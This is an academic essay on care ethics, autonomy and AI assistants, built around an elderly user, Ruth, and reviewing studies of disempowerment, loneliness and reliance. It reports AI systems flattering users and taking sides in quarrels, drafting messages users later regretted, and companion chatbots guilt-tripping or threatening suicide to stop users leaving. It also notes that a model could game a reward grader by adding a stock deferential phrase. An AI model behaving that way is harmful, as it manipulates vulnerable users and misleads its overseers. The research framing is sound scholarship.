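Care ethics and relational autonomy overlap so much that real disagreements can be hard to find. Mackenzie, for example, thinks that one person's vulnerability gives other people duties. The two approaches disagree most clearly about whether a person's need can create a duty that the person's own choice does not cancel.

Chadha-Sridhar (2026), in *Why Do We Owe Duties to Care?*, offers a precise account of how needs ground duties. One rival view is that we owe care because we have accepted it from others. Chadha-Sridhar objects that this would let healthy people off lightly, since they have needed less, and that babies and patients without mental capacity never accepted anything voluntarily. Another view derives the duty from the bare fact that somebody depends on us, but a fact alone doesn't tell us what we ought to do. Chadha-Sridhar combines a general moral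 duty with a fact that activates it, much as a driver's standing reason to stop for pedestrians becomes active when one steps into the road. On this account, one person owes another care when three conditions hold:

- **Need.** The other person has a compelling need, which will lead to significant harm if nobody meets it.
- **Cost.** The first person can help without becoming significantly worse off.
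- **Relationship.** The other person depends on them, whether through a lasting tie such as parenthood or by chance, as when someone comes across a bleeding stranger on an empty road.

The conditions don't include a request for help. A passer-by who throws away a loaf of bread in front of a starving child does wrong even if the child hasn't asked for it. But suppose the hungry person is an adult who understands the situation and refuses the bread.

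A theorist of autonomy can compare the duty to help someone to a debt. A competent adult can release other people from helping her, just as a lender can forgive a loan. Relational theorists add that others should first make sure she had real alternatives and was able to weigh them. But insofar as they owe her this support for the sake of her self-government, its purpose is met once she makes a well-informed refusal.

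The care ethicist answers that a forgiven debt no longer exists, while a man who turns down bread is still hungry. His refusal means that nobody may force him to eat the bread, but his hunger still grounds a duty to help him. A passer-by might leave the loaf within reach, ask whether he would prefer soup, or come back tomorrow.

For Anna, this would mean staying away on Sundays and remaining ready to come back. Ruth could rule out some alternatives too. If she tells Anna not to ask the neighbours about her, then asking them is also an intrusion. Anna's duty still makes a difference, even if Ruth can block every attempt to fulfil it. If Ruth falls ill in March, "you told me not to come" is plainly not an adequate answer from Anna, though it would be if the duty were like a debt. It also matters who has to act next. With her memory failing, Ruth may not remember that she sent Anna away, let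 alone that she could ask her back, so it makes sense for Anna to try again at some point.

This supports persistence and availability, but it gives nobody the power to overrule Ruth. It applies only if her need is compelling. At the address with neighbours and a bus, she might miss Anna's conversation but come to no harm. If Anna is the only person who still sees her, the need is more serious, because nobody else would notice if she stopped eating.

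Some care ethicists narrow the disagreement further. *A Kantian Ethic of Care?* (2005) defends what it calls a nonpaternalistic duty to meet people's needs in ways that safeguard their agency. This duty would lead to much the same conduct as Mackenzie's. The two approaches differ most over people like Sesha, whose needs go far beyond anything that would help her govern herself, and over comfort and company, which matter to Ruth even when they don't affect her ability to decide.

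### Where Anna stands

Anna has no right to visit, so under user sovereignty her interests don't count against sending the message. Care ethicists think this leaves out Anna, whose work the arrangement has depended on.

The cost condition protects Anna. Chadha-Sridhar describes a carer whose employers, the parents of a chronically ill daughter, run out of money to pay her. She is fond of the family, but she has no duty to keep working unpaid and give up the chance of other paid work. Close relatives may have to sacrifice more than an employee, but their duty has limits too. If the appointments are ruining Anna's health, she may cut back even though Ruth wants her to continue. The assistant might help both of them by taking over the paperwork, and a care ethicist should welcome that.

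Anna also has a claim to know what others are relying on her to do. If the message is only "please stop coming", she won't know whether to keep Thursdays free for the hospital. If the assistant takes over the bills and something goes wrong, the bank may well ring Anna, who will have to sort out accounts she hasn't seen for a year. This gives her a claim to be told that she is no longer keeping an eye on the bills, though not to see Ruth's balance, so that neither she nor anyone else assumes she still is.

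Anna's standing falls well short of a veto. Carers have interests of their own, and Anna might prefer to see her mother in a home, or be thinking of her own interest in the house. A defender of user sovereignty can fairly say that Ruth needs at least one helper that isn't weighing her wishes against her daughter's. But an assistant can be on Ruth's side and still tell her that Anna has kept Thursdays free since the spring. Ruth can then decide what the message should say. Her assistant is in no position to settle the separate matter of Anna's need for rest and money.

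### Carers who dominate

Critics say that care ethicists modelled care on a mother and her small child, and so came to see unequal power as natural. Someone who cooks another person's meals, runs her bath and holds her bank card can control nearly everything she does, and calling this care makes the control sound kind. Uma Narayan observed in 1995 that British colonialists described their rule in India as improving the people they ruled.

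Held accepts that benevolent concern can turn into domination, and says this is why we need an ethics of care and not just care. Kittay argues that pretending unequal people are equal can protect the weaker party but hides the question of how the stronger one should behave. For example, a doctor still has power over a feverish patient even though both can vote.

Kittay reserves "care" in its full sense for help that succeeds, while Tronto warns against defining all care as good care, because that definition can hide injustice. Tronto's usage seems safer. If a son keeps his mother's pension "for safekeeping" and says he is caring for her, it is easier to answer that he is doing it badly than to argue about whether it is care.

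So the theory doesn't excuse domination, but in practice the carer is often the only person present to judge whether the care is going well. Someone in Ruth's position needs protections that don't depend on her carer's virtue, such as a lock on her own door and a bank that will talk to her directly. Held would agree, since she gives rights priority in law and thinks families must also meet basic requirements of justice. She still regards care as the more fundamental value, because nobody would survive childhood without it.

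### Praising unpaid work

If caring has been women's work, and men have imposed much of it, an ethics that celebrates caring might persuade women to accept more of it. Some feminists have borrowed Nietzsche's phrase "slave morality" to describe such an ethics. Kittay replies that people in subordinate positions may have noticed something valuable that their masters missed. She adds that if they stop valuing it once they gain power, they are likely to treat the next carers with the same contempt they once faced.

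That defends the value of the work but does not address who does it. Doulia partly answers this, as does Diemut Bubeck's argument, which Held reports. Carers have limited time and energy, so they must constantly decide whose needs come first. Questions of fairness therefore arise within care, and an ethics that praised caring while ignoring how society distributes the burden would contribute to the exploitation of women and of the minority groups who do much of the paid care work.

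Under doulia, a carer's allowance and a free weekend each month would make Anna's life easier, but they might also make it easier for her brother to go on doing nothing. Supporting carers is a different reform from sharing the work, and can delay it. Kittay's idea that all of us owe something to carers does at least give Anna a reason to ask her brother for help.

### "Care" as control

Disabled activists have made the most damaging criticism, because care is supposed to benefit them. Kittay quotes the British sociologist Michael Oliver, who argued in 1989 that economic, political and social forces, not physical limitations, create disabled people's dependency. A British federation of disabled people's organisations complained that the supposed need to be "looked after" had turned many of its members into passive recipients of professional interventions, which helped the professionals' careers.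 Judy Heumann, a founder of the independent living movement in the United States, said that independence meant "being able to make independent decisions", not doing things physically alone. On this view, a woman who can't dress herself is independent if she hires an assistant and decides which shirt to wear.

The British writer Jenny Morris argued in the 1990s that "care" had come to mean taking charge of people and was incompatible with giving them power. She also criticised feminist research on carers for treating disabled people as a burden and overlooking the many disabled women who look after others. Ruth could be treated the same way if concern for Anna's lost wages led people to see Ruth as the cause of the loss. The American philosopher Anita Silvers pointed out in 1995 that helpers choose what help to offer, while a person who turns it down may get none. She feared that replacing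 equality with care would mean disabled people had to please their helpers.

Kittay answers that nobody is really independent, and that a movement built on choice leaves out people like Sesha. She asks what has become of the independence of the assistant who does the washing and dressing. She also suspects that governments like the ideal of independence because it saves money, since the preamble to the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 cites the billions of dollars that dependency costs as a problem. Dependence can also have rewards. Gilligan found that some high-school girls defined dependence as the opposite of independence, and others as the opposite of isolation. The comedian Richard Pryor said that multiple sclerosis was the best thing that had ever happened to him, because he had never trusted anyone until he needed help to cross a room.

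Pryor's remark is moving, but it doesn't justify making other people learn trust the same way. Kittay's first answer doesn't count against Heumann, who never claimed that disabled people could manage without help. They disagree about who should direct the help. Decent pay and working conditions would also address much of Kittay's worry about assistants. Silvers's fear has a partial answer too. Kittay thinks care ethics supports entitlements to attendants, equipment and suitable housing, and people don't have to charm anyone to get what they are entitled to. Kittay is most convincing about people who can't direct their own care even with support.

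The pattern Oliver described can reappear with new technology. *Care, Autonomy, and Technology Workshop Report* (Salem, Hertog and colleagues, 2023) summarises a one-day Oxford workshop with participants from research, business and the public sector. They described how public bodies decide which care technologies to buy, although these bodies have the least contact with the people who will live with the technology. Those people tend to have the fewest ways to influence the decision, and some can't refuse. This evidence comes from one group of specialists, not a survey.

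Ruth can still say who should help her, with what, and on which days, so Heumann's model fits her better than one drawn from Sesha's life. Anyone who cites her mild memory loss as a reason to take charge is doing what Morris described. Heumann's model will fit less well if Ruth's memory gets much worse. She could prepare for that by telling Anna now, perhaps in the same message that ends the Sunday visits, what help she would accept later and from whom.

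## What studies of isolated and reliant users have found

Whether three hours a day with an assistant harms Ruth is partly a question of fact. Researchers have begun to study people who rely on AI for company, comfort and decisions, though most participants have been much younger than she is. Nearly all of this work faces two difficulties. Lonely people may use chatbots because they are lonely, so it is hard to tell how the chatbots affect them. A conversation that cheers someone up tonight could also leave them lonelier months later.

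### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed conversations rather than individual people. It covered 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product, although the results were unflattering.

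The researchers call people *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals someone's values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for each of these. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". It also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: vulnerability, attachment to the AI, reliance on it, and a tendency to treat it as an authority.

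| Rating | What it means | Conversations per million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes things up | 760 |
| Severe value judgement distortion potential | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | Between 100 and 760 |
| Severe action distortion potential | The user hands over many decisions in several parts of life | Between 100 and 760 |
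| Severe vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or danger | About 3,300 |
| Actual reality distortion | The user appears to adopt a distorted belief | 480 |
| Actual action distortion | The user appears to act against their own values | 180 |

Severe reality distortion potential occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, and severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe distortion potential of some kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

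These rates are per conversation, not per person. Someone who had three average conversations a day would encounter severe reality distortion potential about once in 14 months, but hardly anyone has an average mix of conversations. It might occur every night for a man who believes his neighbours are spying on him, and never for a programmer.

Reality distortion affects premise 1, that people are normally the best judges of their own lives, and the word "informed" in premise 2. Value judgement distortion is a problem for premise 3, that the assistant needs no further justification because its values come from the user. If Ruth asks whether Anna is selfish and adopts the answer, the assistant has supplied the value. Action distortion affects premise 2, because carrying out a choice respects the person only if the act expresses what they chose. In about 50 of the conversations with signs of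 actual action distortion, people had sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many regretted it, and a typical comment was "it wasn't me".

The rates depend on the accuracy of the model that rated the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale it could still have confused "moderate" with "severe". Small errors matter because severe cases are so rare. If the model wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, false alarms would account for about 500 of the 760 conversations rated severe. Cases could also have been missed, since the first screening lost roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations, and a user who regrets a message may never come back to mention it. Other assistants have different users and usage habits, so a companion app could have much higher rates.

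### What users approved of

Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average only when users showed signs of having acted or made judgments against their own values, and many of those users had expressed regret.

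This pattern makes sense because people can tell when a message has gone badly, but they can't tell that a belief is false by how it feels. The pattern supports Mill's claim that people know their own feelings better than outsiders do, but not the further claim that they can tell from those feelings whether an adviser is misleading them.

The comparison is limited because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Some of them may also really want to defer, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, and on Friedman's theory a considered wish to defer can be autonomous. Conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025, but the people leaving ratings may have changed, or users may have grown more willing to confide.

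High approval would matter more if training on it made models give more disempowering answers. To test this, the team wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit such answers and generated 32 answers to each. They then used a preference model, also called a reward model, which scores answers in training, to pick the best answer from increasingly large sets of candidates. If the model scored disempowering answers higher, their share of the picks should have risen as the sets grew, but it stayed roughly the same.

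That result is reassuring about one preference model, which Anthropic had trained to reward honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. It also means that ordinary training of this kind would not remove the problem. The model that graded the answers was also noisy, and sometimes graded the same advice differently depending on whether the assistant had added a phrase such as "but you know best". An assistant trained to satisfy such a grader might learn only to add the phrase.

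### Outcomes without capacities

Sharma and colleagues write that situational disempowerment "concerns outcomes, not capacities". They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to perceive the world accurately, to judge it by their own values or to act on those values. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has a satellite navigator, for example, has lost a skill without being disempowered.

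This is a reasonable way to avoid treating every convenience as a harm, but it leaves out much of what relational theorists care about. If the assistant pays Ruth's bills correctly for a year, each conversation could be rated "none", even if she can no longer make sense of a bill by the end. Sharma and colleagues might agree that she needs this skill to understand her situation, but they examined each conversation on its own, so they could not detect that she had lost it. To detect such a loss, a study would have to test people's ability to handle their own post before they got an assistant and again a year later.

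The study's definition of disempowerment also leaves out opportunity. A person who values close friendships but lives too far from anyone to have them doesn't count as disempowered, so long as she sees her situation clearly and acts on her values. Ruth would therefore score the same at the address with neighbours and a bus as at the one without. The definition is closer to procedural accounts of autonomy than to Oshana's, and the study's low rates of disempowerment can't show that reliant users have much control over their lives.

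The researchers found that about a quarter of the conversations that showed moderate or severe reliance came from users whose other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Most of the rest came from users who had some support, but with gaps that the AI was filling.

### Lonely people seek out chatbots

*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support or other help with their mental health. Almost half of users in severe psychological distress had done so. This difference would make people who seek support from AI look worse off than other users even if the AI had no effect on them. For example, if ten of every 100 users were severely distressed (an invented figure), about five of those ten and 27 of the other 90 would seek support from AI.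 Severe distress would then be about twice as common among those who sought support (16%) as among those who did not (7%).

The best-known study of companion users has this problem. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters. Of these, 237 also donated chat histories totalling 464,687 messages. Only 11.8% of participants named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner".

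People who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots reported lower well-being than equally intense users who gave other reasons. The gap was about as large as the one between single participants and those in relationships (regression coefficients of −0.48 and −0.47, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.70 to −0.25 for companionship). It was wider among people who used chatbots more intensely and among those who confided in them more. These last two findings disappeared when the researchers classified people by how they described their chatbot instead of by their stated main reason. In the survey answers, more intense use was itself associated with higher well-being.

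Selection probably explains some of the gap. Participants with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and having few of them is strongly associated with low well-being. In a model that controlled for the size of participants' social networks but not for how intensively they used chatbots, the coefficient for companionship shrank to −0.22.

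Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship use looked better among people with few confidants than among people with many, as we would expect if companions made up for missing friends. Their tests favoured the conclusion that any such difference was negligible. This is evidence against a companion being either especially good or especially bad for someone as isolated as Ruth, but it may be weak evidence about her, since only 6.8% of the participants were over 50.

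Zhang and colleagues point out that a survey taken at a single time can't establish cause and effect. Their university was less careful when it publicized the study. In Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, the senior researcher Diyi Yang said that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", which may be true but is not something this survey can show.

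Findings among older people are more encouraging. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports that older people in Guangzhou who used AI for company were less lonely than those who did not, and that the difference was larger among people with few human ties. It also reports that, among those who used AI for company, people who were more emotionally dependent on it were lonelier. According to *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a large Japanese study found that companion use was most positively associated with well-being among very lonely people.

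The Guangzhou survey has the same weakness as Zhang's, and its sample was not random. Cheerful, capable old people may be more willing to try a new device. But the conflicting results are a good reason not to infer from Ruth's three hours a day that the assistant is making her lonely. They also give a provider no basis for treating isolated users' choices as suspect, and it would need one to set premise 1 aside for them.

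### Comfort tonight and loneliness next year

Experiments avoid selection bias by assigning people to use a chatbot or do something else. Their short-term results favour AI companions. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to one made people less lonely at the time, both in a single day and over a week. Stanford Social Innovation Review reports that the effect was about as large as that of talking to a person.

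A longer trial gave a less favourable result. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-term university students to text a randomly chosen first-year student, chat with an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. Those who chatted with the AI did no better than those who kept a journal. Li said in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) that the team had thought the two kinds of conversation might be equally helpful.

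These experiments are compatible, because a chat can make someone feel less lonely right afterwards without making them less lonely a fortnight later. Unlike the chatbot, the students' partners were also new to the same university and might have become friends. Ruth has no similar group of fellow newcomers to meet. The trial suggests that a pen friend might help her more than the assistant does, but it doesn't show that she would be better off with neither.

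*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. They were randomly assigned to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. None of these differences had a statistically significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI or problematic use.

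Everyone in those conditions used a chatbot, so the comparisons could not show whether using one was better or worse than going without. A review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, notes that heavy or emotionally expressive use in the long trial was associated with more reliance and loneliness. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy use, so this could again be a selection effect. Sharma and colleagues mention two more randomised trials of sustained use, led by Kirk and by Luettgau, neither of which found a clear lasting benefit to well-being. According to its title, Luettgau's paper also reports that people readily follow personal advice from AI.

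The longest-running evidence comes from *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), which surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. It asked how often people had used chatbots for social purposes, including advice on life decisions, and how emotionally isolated they had felt. People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that.

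Lonely people do turn to chatbots more, but this selection may not fully explain the link between loneliness and chatbot use. When Folk and Dunn used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted a loss of connection. The evidence that chatbot use makes people lonelier therefore rests on answers to one question about emotional isolation, in an analysis that they call exploratory. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. The researchers asked about events such as breakups and moving house, but they can't rule out other changes that might both drive people towards chatbots and make them lonelier. Folk told 404 Media that the effects were small in both directions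 and cautioned against calling the pattern a "spiral".

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* offers one possible explanation for such mixed results. Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness at the next survey but more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The study was short and observational, and the researchers could not get a stricter version of their statistical model to work, so the explanation is still a guess. If it applies to Ruth, the assistant makes her evenings less lonely but also makes her a little more anxious about phoning people.

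In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn compares chatbots to potato crisps, which are worth eating if you are starving but shouldn't replace dinner. She also says that nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people. Her comparison doesn't resolve the case of people who most need human company but may have only a chatbot.

These findings weaken premise 1 in a limited way. Ruth is almost certainly right that talking to the assistant cheers her up, but she can't tell by introspection whether it will leave her slightly lonelier in a year, and neither can Anna or the provider. Ruth might like to know about a small average effect among thousands of other people, but it is a poor reason for anyone else to overrule her.

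### Taking sides and rehearsing

The evidence on quarrels shows causes more clearly because it comes from experiments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, the researchers controlled which kind of model people talked to, so selection can't easily explain why flattered participants were less willing to repair a conflict. The main limit is that people who are less willing to make up may still do so later.

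The analysis of Claude's conversations suggests that this kind of flattery also occurs outside the laboratory. The most common mechanism of reality distortion was agreeing with what the user already believed, and the most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling. In some conversations about relationships, the assistant called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side and told the user to leave. Users rarely pushed back.

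In another experiment, reported by the Association for Psychological Science, Maheshka, Folk and Dunn asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the other half used the AI for something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The AI's encouraging manner made no difference to how they rated the real conversation, so it didn't seem to set them up for disappointment.

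The sycophantic model told people who was right, whereas the rehearsal helped them work out how to begin. With an assistant, Ruth might spend an hour hearing that Anna takes her for granted, or ten minutes practising how to ask Anna for shorter visits. If she wants Anna to stop coming altogether, a rehearsal could help her say so in her own words.

Both experiments bear on premise 2. The flattered participants were less likely to have heard about the other person's point of view, so an assistant that acted on their wishes would be carrying out a less informed choice. The people who rehearsed had already decided what they needed to do, and the AI helped them do it, which a believer in user sovereignty can welcome without reservation.

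### Companions that resist being left

In Hutt's account, consumers are sovereign because they can take their custom elsewhere. Some companion chatbots discourage users from leaving, whereas the Meta chatbot trained on heart emojis learned to say goodbye. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen of them also shared extracts from their chats in a diary study. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. Some made unwanted sexual advances or begged for love, and one threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up.

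Chen and Hiniker call these *relationship-based deceptive patterns*, meaning designs that benefit the product by exploiting people's readiness to look after a relationship. They recruited participants through online forums and by approaching people who had posted about their experiences, so the study shows that such behaviour happens and how it feels, but not how common it is. An audit described by Harvard D3 gives a little evidence of how common it is. De Freitas and colleagues examined five major companion platforms and found that all of them used emotionally manipulative tactics when users signalled that they were leaving. Some tactics made users feel guilty, and others implied that they were not free to go. A general assistant like Ruth's may behave quite differently from these companion apps.

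When a person stays because a chatbot has made them feel guilty, that gives the provider little evidence of what they want. The manipulation also works through responsiveness to other people's needs, a quality that care ethicists value. Someone with that quality will find it harder to close an app that says it is lonely, and Ruth, who spent years looking after a husband and a daughter, might find it harder than most.

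None of this is an argument against user sovereignty, which is as incompatible with a provider putting its own interest in place of the user's choice as any relational theory is. But that interest, like training on ratings, can shape an assistant's conduct in ways that premise 3 overlooks. Long hours of use also don't prove that people chose to spend that time.

### Reliance, attachment and addiction

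In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) count emotional reliance as overreliance when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. They don't set a limit on hours. They separately look for *relational harm*, meaning bad consequences that arise through the relationship with the AI, such as withdrawal from other people.

They applied these definitions to 114 conversation histories that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, a companion app. They left out histories that consisted only of storytelling, because a character's despair may not be the user's own. Five trained readers found at least one behaviour relevant to overreliance in 72 of the 114 histories (63.2%), but signs of harm in only 12 (10.5%). These behaviours appeared in only about one in ten of the users' messages.

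The 63.2% figure is higher than the rates for Claude, but the two studies measured different things. Nguyen and colleagues studied companion apps, read whole histories and counted even a single instance of behaviour such as repeatedly seeking support. Their figures come from a small group of volunteers, and many of the histories were too short to show reliance developing, since half of those with usable dates covered no more than a few hours. They also found that the behaviours often occurred without visible harm, and therefore recommend responding to patterns that recur and build up, not to isolated signs.

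Some researchers go further and speak of addiction. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that Karen Shen and colleagues found addictive patterns of chatbot use that affected some people's daily lives. The researchers attribute this partly to how easily chatbots grant almost any wish. Reviewers writing in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* were more sceptical. Dolan's *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (2026) reports that they examined 12 studies and concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots. But the studies did not establish that these bonds amount to true psychological attachment or to a distinct behavioural addiction, and people's involvement varied widely.

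The research is mostly too weak to show whether users of conversational AI are addicted. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, assessed 22 empirical studies of reliance on conversational AI and related problems, and judged that 16 provided weaker evidence and six moderate evidence. Yan selected and graded the studies alone, so another reader might have graded some of them differently. Strong feelings don't prove addiction either. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that some users grieve when an update changes a companion's personality, but people grieve for many things they were never addicted to.

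Better evidence will be hard to get, because conversations with chatbots are private and companies hold most of the records. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a team at Carnegie Mellon University that is using court documents and simulated users instead. Court cases can show how a relationship with a chatbot went wrong, but they leave out users who had no such problems.

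Calling someone addicted matters for premise 1 because it changes how others treat her choices. Narayan's thin standard protects normal adults without serious impairments, so a diagnosis of addiction would give Anna or a provider a respectable reason to say that Ruth no longer qualifies for its protection. The evidence doesn't support that conclusion about someone merely because she talks to an assistant for three hours a day.

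## Who owes care to a dependent user: the machine, the provider and the state

Ruth depends on her assistant, though she may not be addicted to it. It keeps her company in the evenings, and she wants it to pay her bills too. Someone should be responsible for whether this goes well. The assistant talks to her every day, the provider controls how the assistant behaves, and the state decides what providers may sell and what other help Ruth can get.

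### Can an assistant care?

Noddings's account of care in *Caring* (1984) seems to exclude machines. She thought that a carer has to be receptive to another person and then feel her own motives shift towards that person's needs. Like Kittay after her, she thought that the other person also had to respond. Ruth can respond to an assistant, but it isn't caring for her in Noddings's sense if it has no motives of its own to shift.

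Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* that current AI systems, which they assume have no conscious experience, cannot want a person to do well for that person's own sake. An assistant is helpful because of its programming, and the provider can change that programming or stop the service when the payments stop. Human attention is also scarce. Anna's Sunday visit to Ruth is meaningful partly because Anna could have been somewhere else, whereas an assistant can talk to Ruth and a million other people at once.

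Reciprocity is missing too, because a system without experiences has no welfare for anyone to look after. Earp and colleagues mention users who still comfort an AI companion when it reports feeling sad. They think this could be good practice for human relationships, but it also uses up time, feeling and sometimes money that might have gone to someone who would benefit. Ruth can do things for Anna, such as asking about her bad back or saving her the comfortable chair. If Ruth misses being useful to somebody, an assistant can only seem to meet that need.

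However, people who feel little for those they help still provide a great deal of good care. The cooks who prepare meals for housebound pensioners have never met most of them. Earp and colleagues distinguish *caring about* a person from *caring behaviour*, which meets the person's needs whatever the motive. Most patients would be glad of a gentle wash even if the nurse was thinking about her holiday. Strong feelings can also get in the way, since carers burn out and relatives lose their tempers. An assistant doesn't tire, and someone who is ashamed of a problem may find it easier to mention to a machine. In some studies that Earp and colleagues cite, people perceived AI replies as more empathetic than human ones.

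An assistant's motive matters little when it pays a gas bill. It matters more when the assistant provides company, because some lonely people want to be important to somebody, and an assistant that says they are important to it is telling them something false. Motive also affects what happens once helping becomes inconvenient. Earp and colleagues compare an assistant to a nanny. Parents who can no longer afford the nanny will still worry about how the child copes, and the nanny may worry too. A provider that closes a service might have no such concern for its users, and the assistant can't have it on the provider's behalf.

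An assistant can therefore do much of what good carers do, but it can't commit to continuing. Any assurance Ruth gets about next year has to come from the people who run the assistant.

Those people face a dilemma about how much to tell Ruth. She may be upset if the assistant keeps reminding her that its kindness depends on a company's decisions, but if it seldom mentions this, she may confide in it as though it were loyal to her. Memory loss makes the choice harder, because she won't remember a clear explanation given on the first day, and repeating it every evening could feel cruel. After months of instant, patient answers, Ruth may also mistake the ordinary tiredness in her daughter Anna's voice for coldness. Earp and colleagues report early evidence that people who deal with AI agents come to expect quicker help from human agents.

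### A minimum standard for the relationship

In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind, agree that an assistant can only simulate care. They ask instead when a relationship between a person and an assistant is *appropriate*, by which they mean only that nothing about it is inappropriate. Beyond that minimum, people can want whatever they like from an assistant. They take the standard's four values from human relationships.

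- **Benefit.** The relationship should not do more harm than good over time. People may follow bad advice more readily from something that feels like a friend.
- **Flourishing.** It should leave people room to develop. An assistant that always agrees gives its user little reason to question an assumption, and may make other people seem unreasonably difficult.
- **Autonomy.** It should not exploit emotional dependence, which Manzini and colleagues understand as finding it hard or impossible to part with the assistant. They want developers to test for such dependence and never to design for it.
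- **Care.** If people come to rely on an assistant for things they need, the developer should commit itself to those needs.

The value of care applies most directly to Ruth's bills. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired man who doesn't sign up for a programme that helps people get around the city, because his assistant already guides him. If the developer then drops that feature, he has neither the assistant's guidance nor a place on the programme. Developers can cause losses like this without facing comparable consequences.

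Manzini and colleagues conclude that developers may owe dependent users more than companies usually owe their customers. They compare developers to doctors and therapists, though they don't claim that exactly the same duties apply. At the least, a developer should consult users about their needs, make sure it is competent to meet them, and reduce the harm if it has to withdraw the service. A developer that lacks the competence to meet a need should not offer to do so.

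These duties fall on the company and don't restrict Ruth's choices, so they are compatible with user sovereignty. Flourishing is more contentious. Manzini and colleagues ask whether assistants should follow users' revealed preferences or some idea of their long-term interests, and they leave the question to further research. They do say that assistants should support personal growth only for users who want it. Without that condition, a developer could decide that Ruth needed more friction in her life and add it against her wishes.

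The duty of care also needs a time limit. A small company that had to promise Ruth a service for life would probably never offer one. But a company can usually promise to keep the service running until she has another, and for bills and medicines that may be most of what she needs.

### The power to rewrite a companion

Lange (2026), who also contributed to *Relational Norms*, thinks the problem goes deeper than unkept commitments. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange argues that philosophers have spent too long asking whether an AI has the right properties to be a friend, and have overlooked who controls it.

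1. Companion products encourage people to expect what they would expect of a friend, such as commitment, safety in confiding, and the chance to make up after a quarrel. Memory, a name and a warm manner all contribute to this.
2. These expectations presuppose three conditions. Each party's contributions come from that party (*independence*). No outsider can decide at will how either party behaves (*non-control*). No outsider can replace one of them while the relationship apparently carries on (*non-substitutability*).
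3. Companion products fail all three. The provider specifies the personality, can rewrite it, and can put a different model behind the same name and chat history.
4. The provider therefore has *unilateral relationship revision power*. It can change how the AI treats the user, and the user can't call it to account within the conversation.
5. Anyone who knowingly leads other people to rely on them takes on obligations about that reliance.
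6. It is a further wrong to encourage expectations that the arrangement cannot sustain.
7. So there is a serious moral reason against designing companions in this way, though other considerations may outweigh it.

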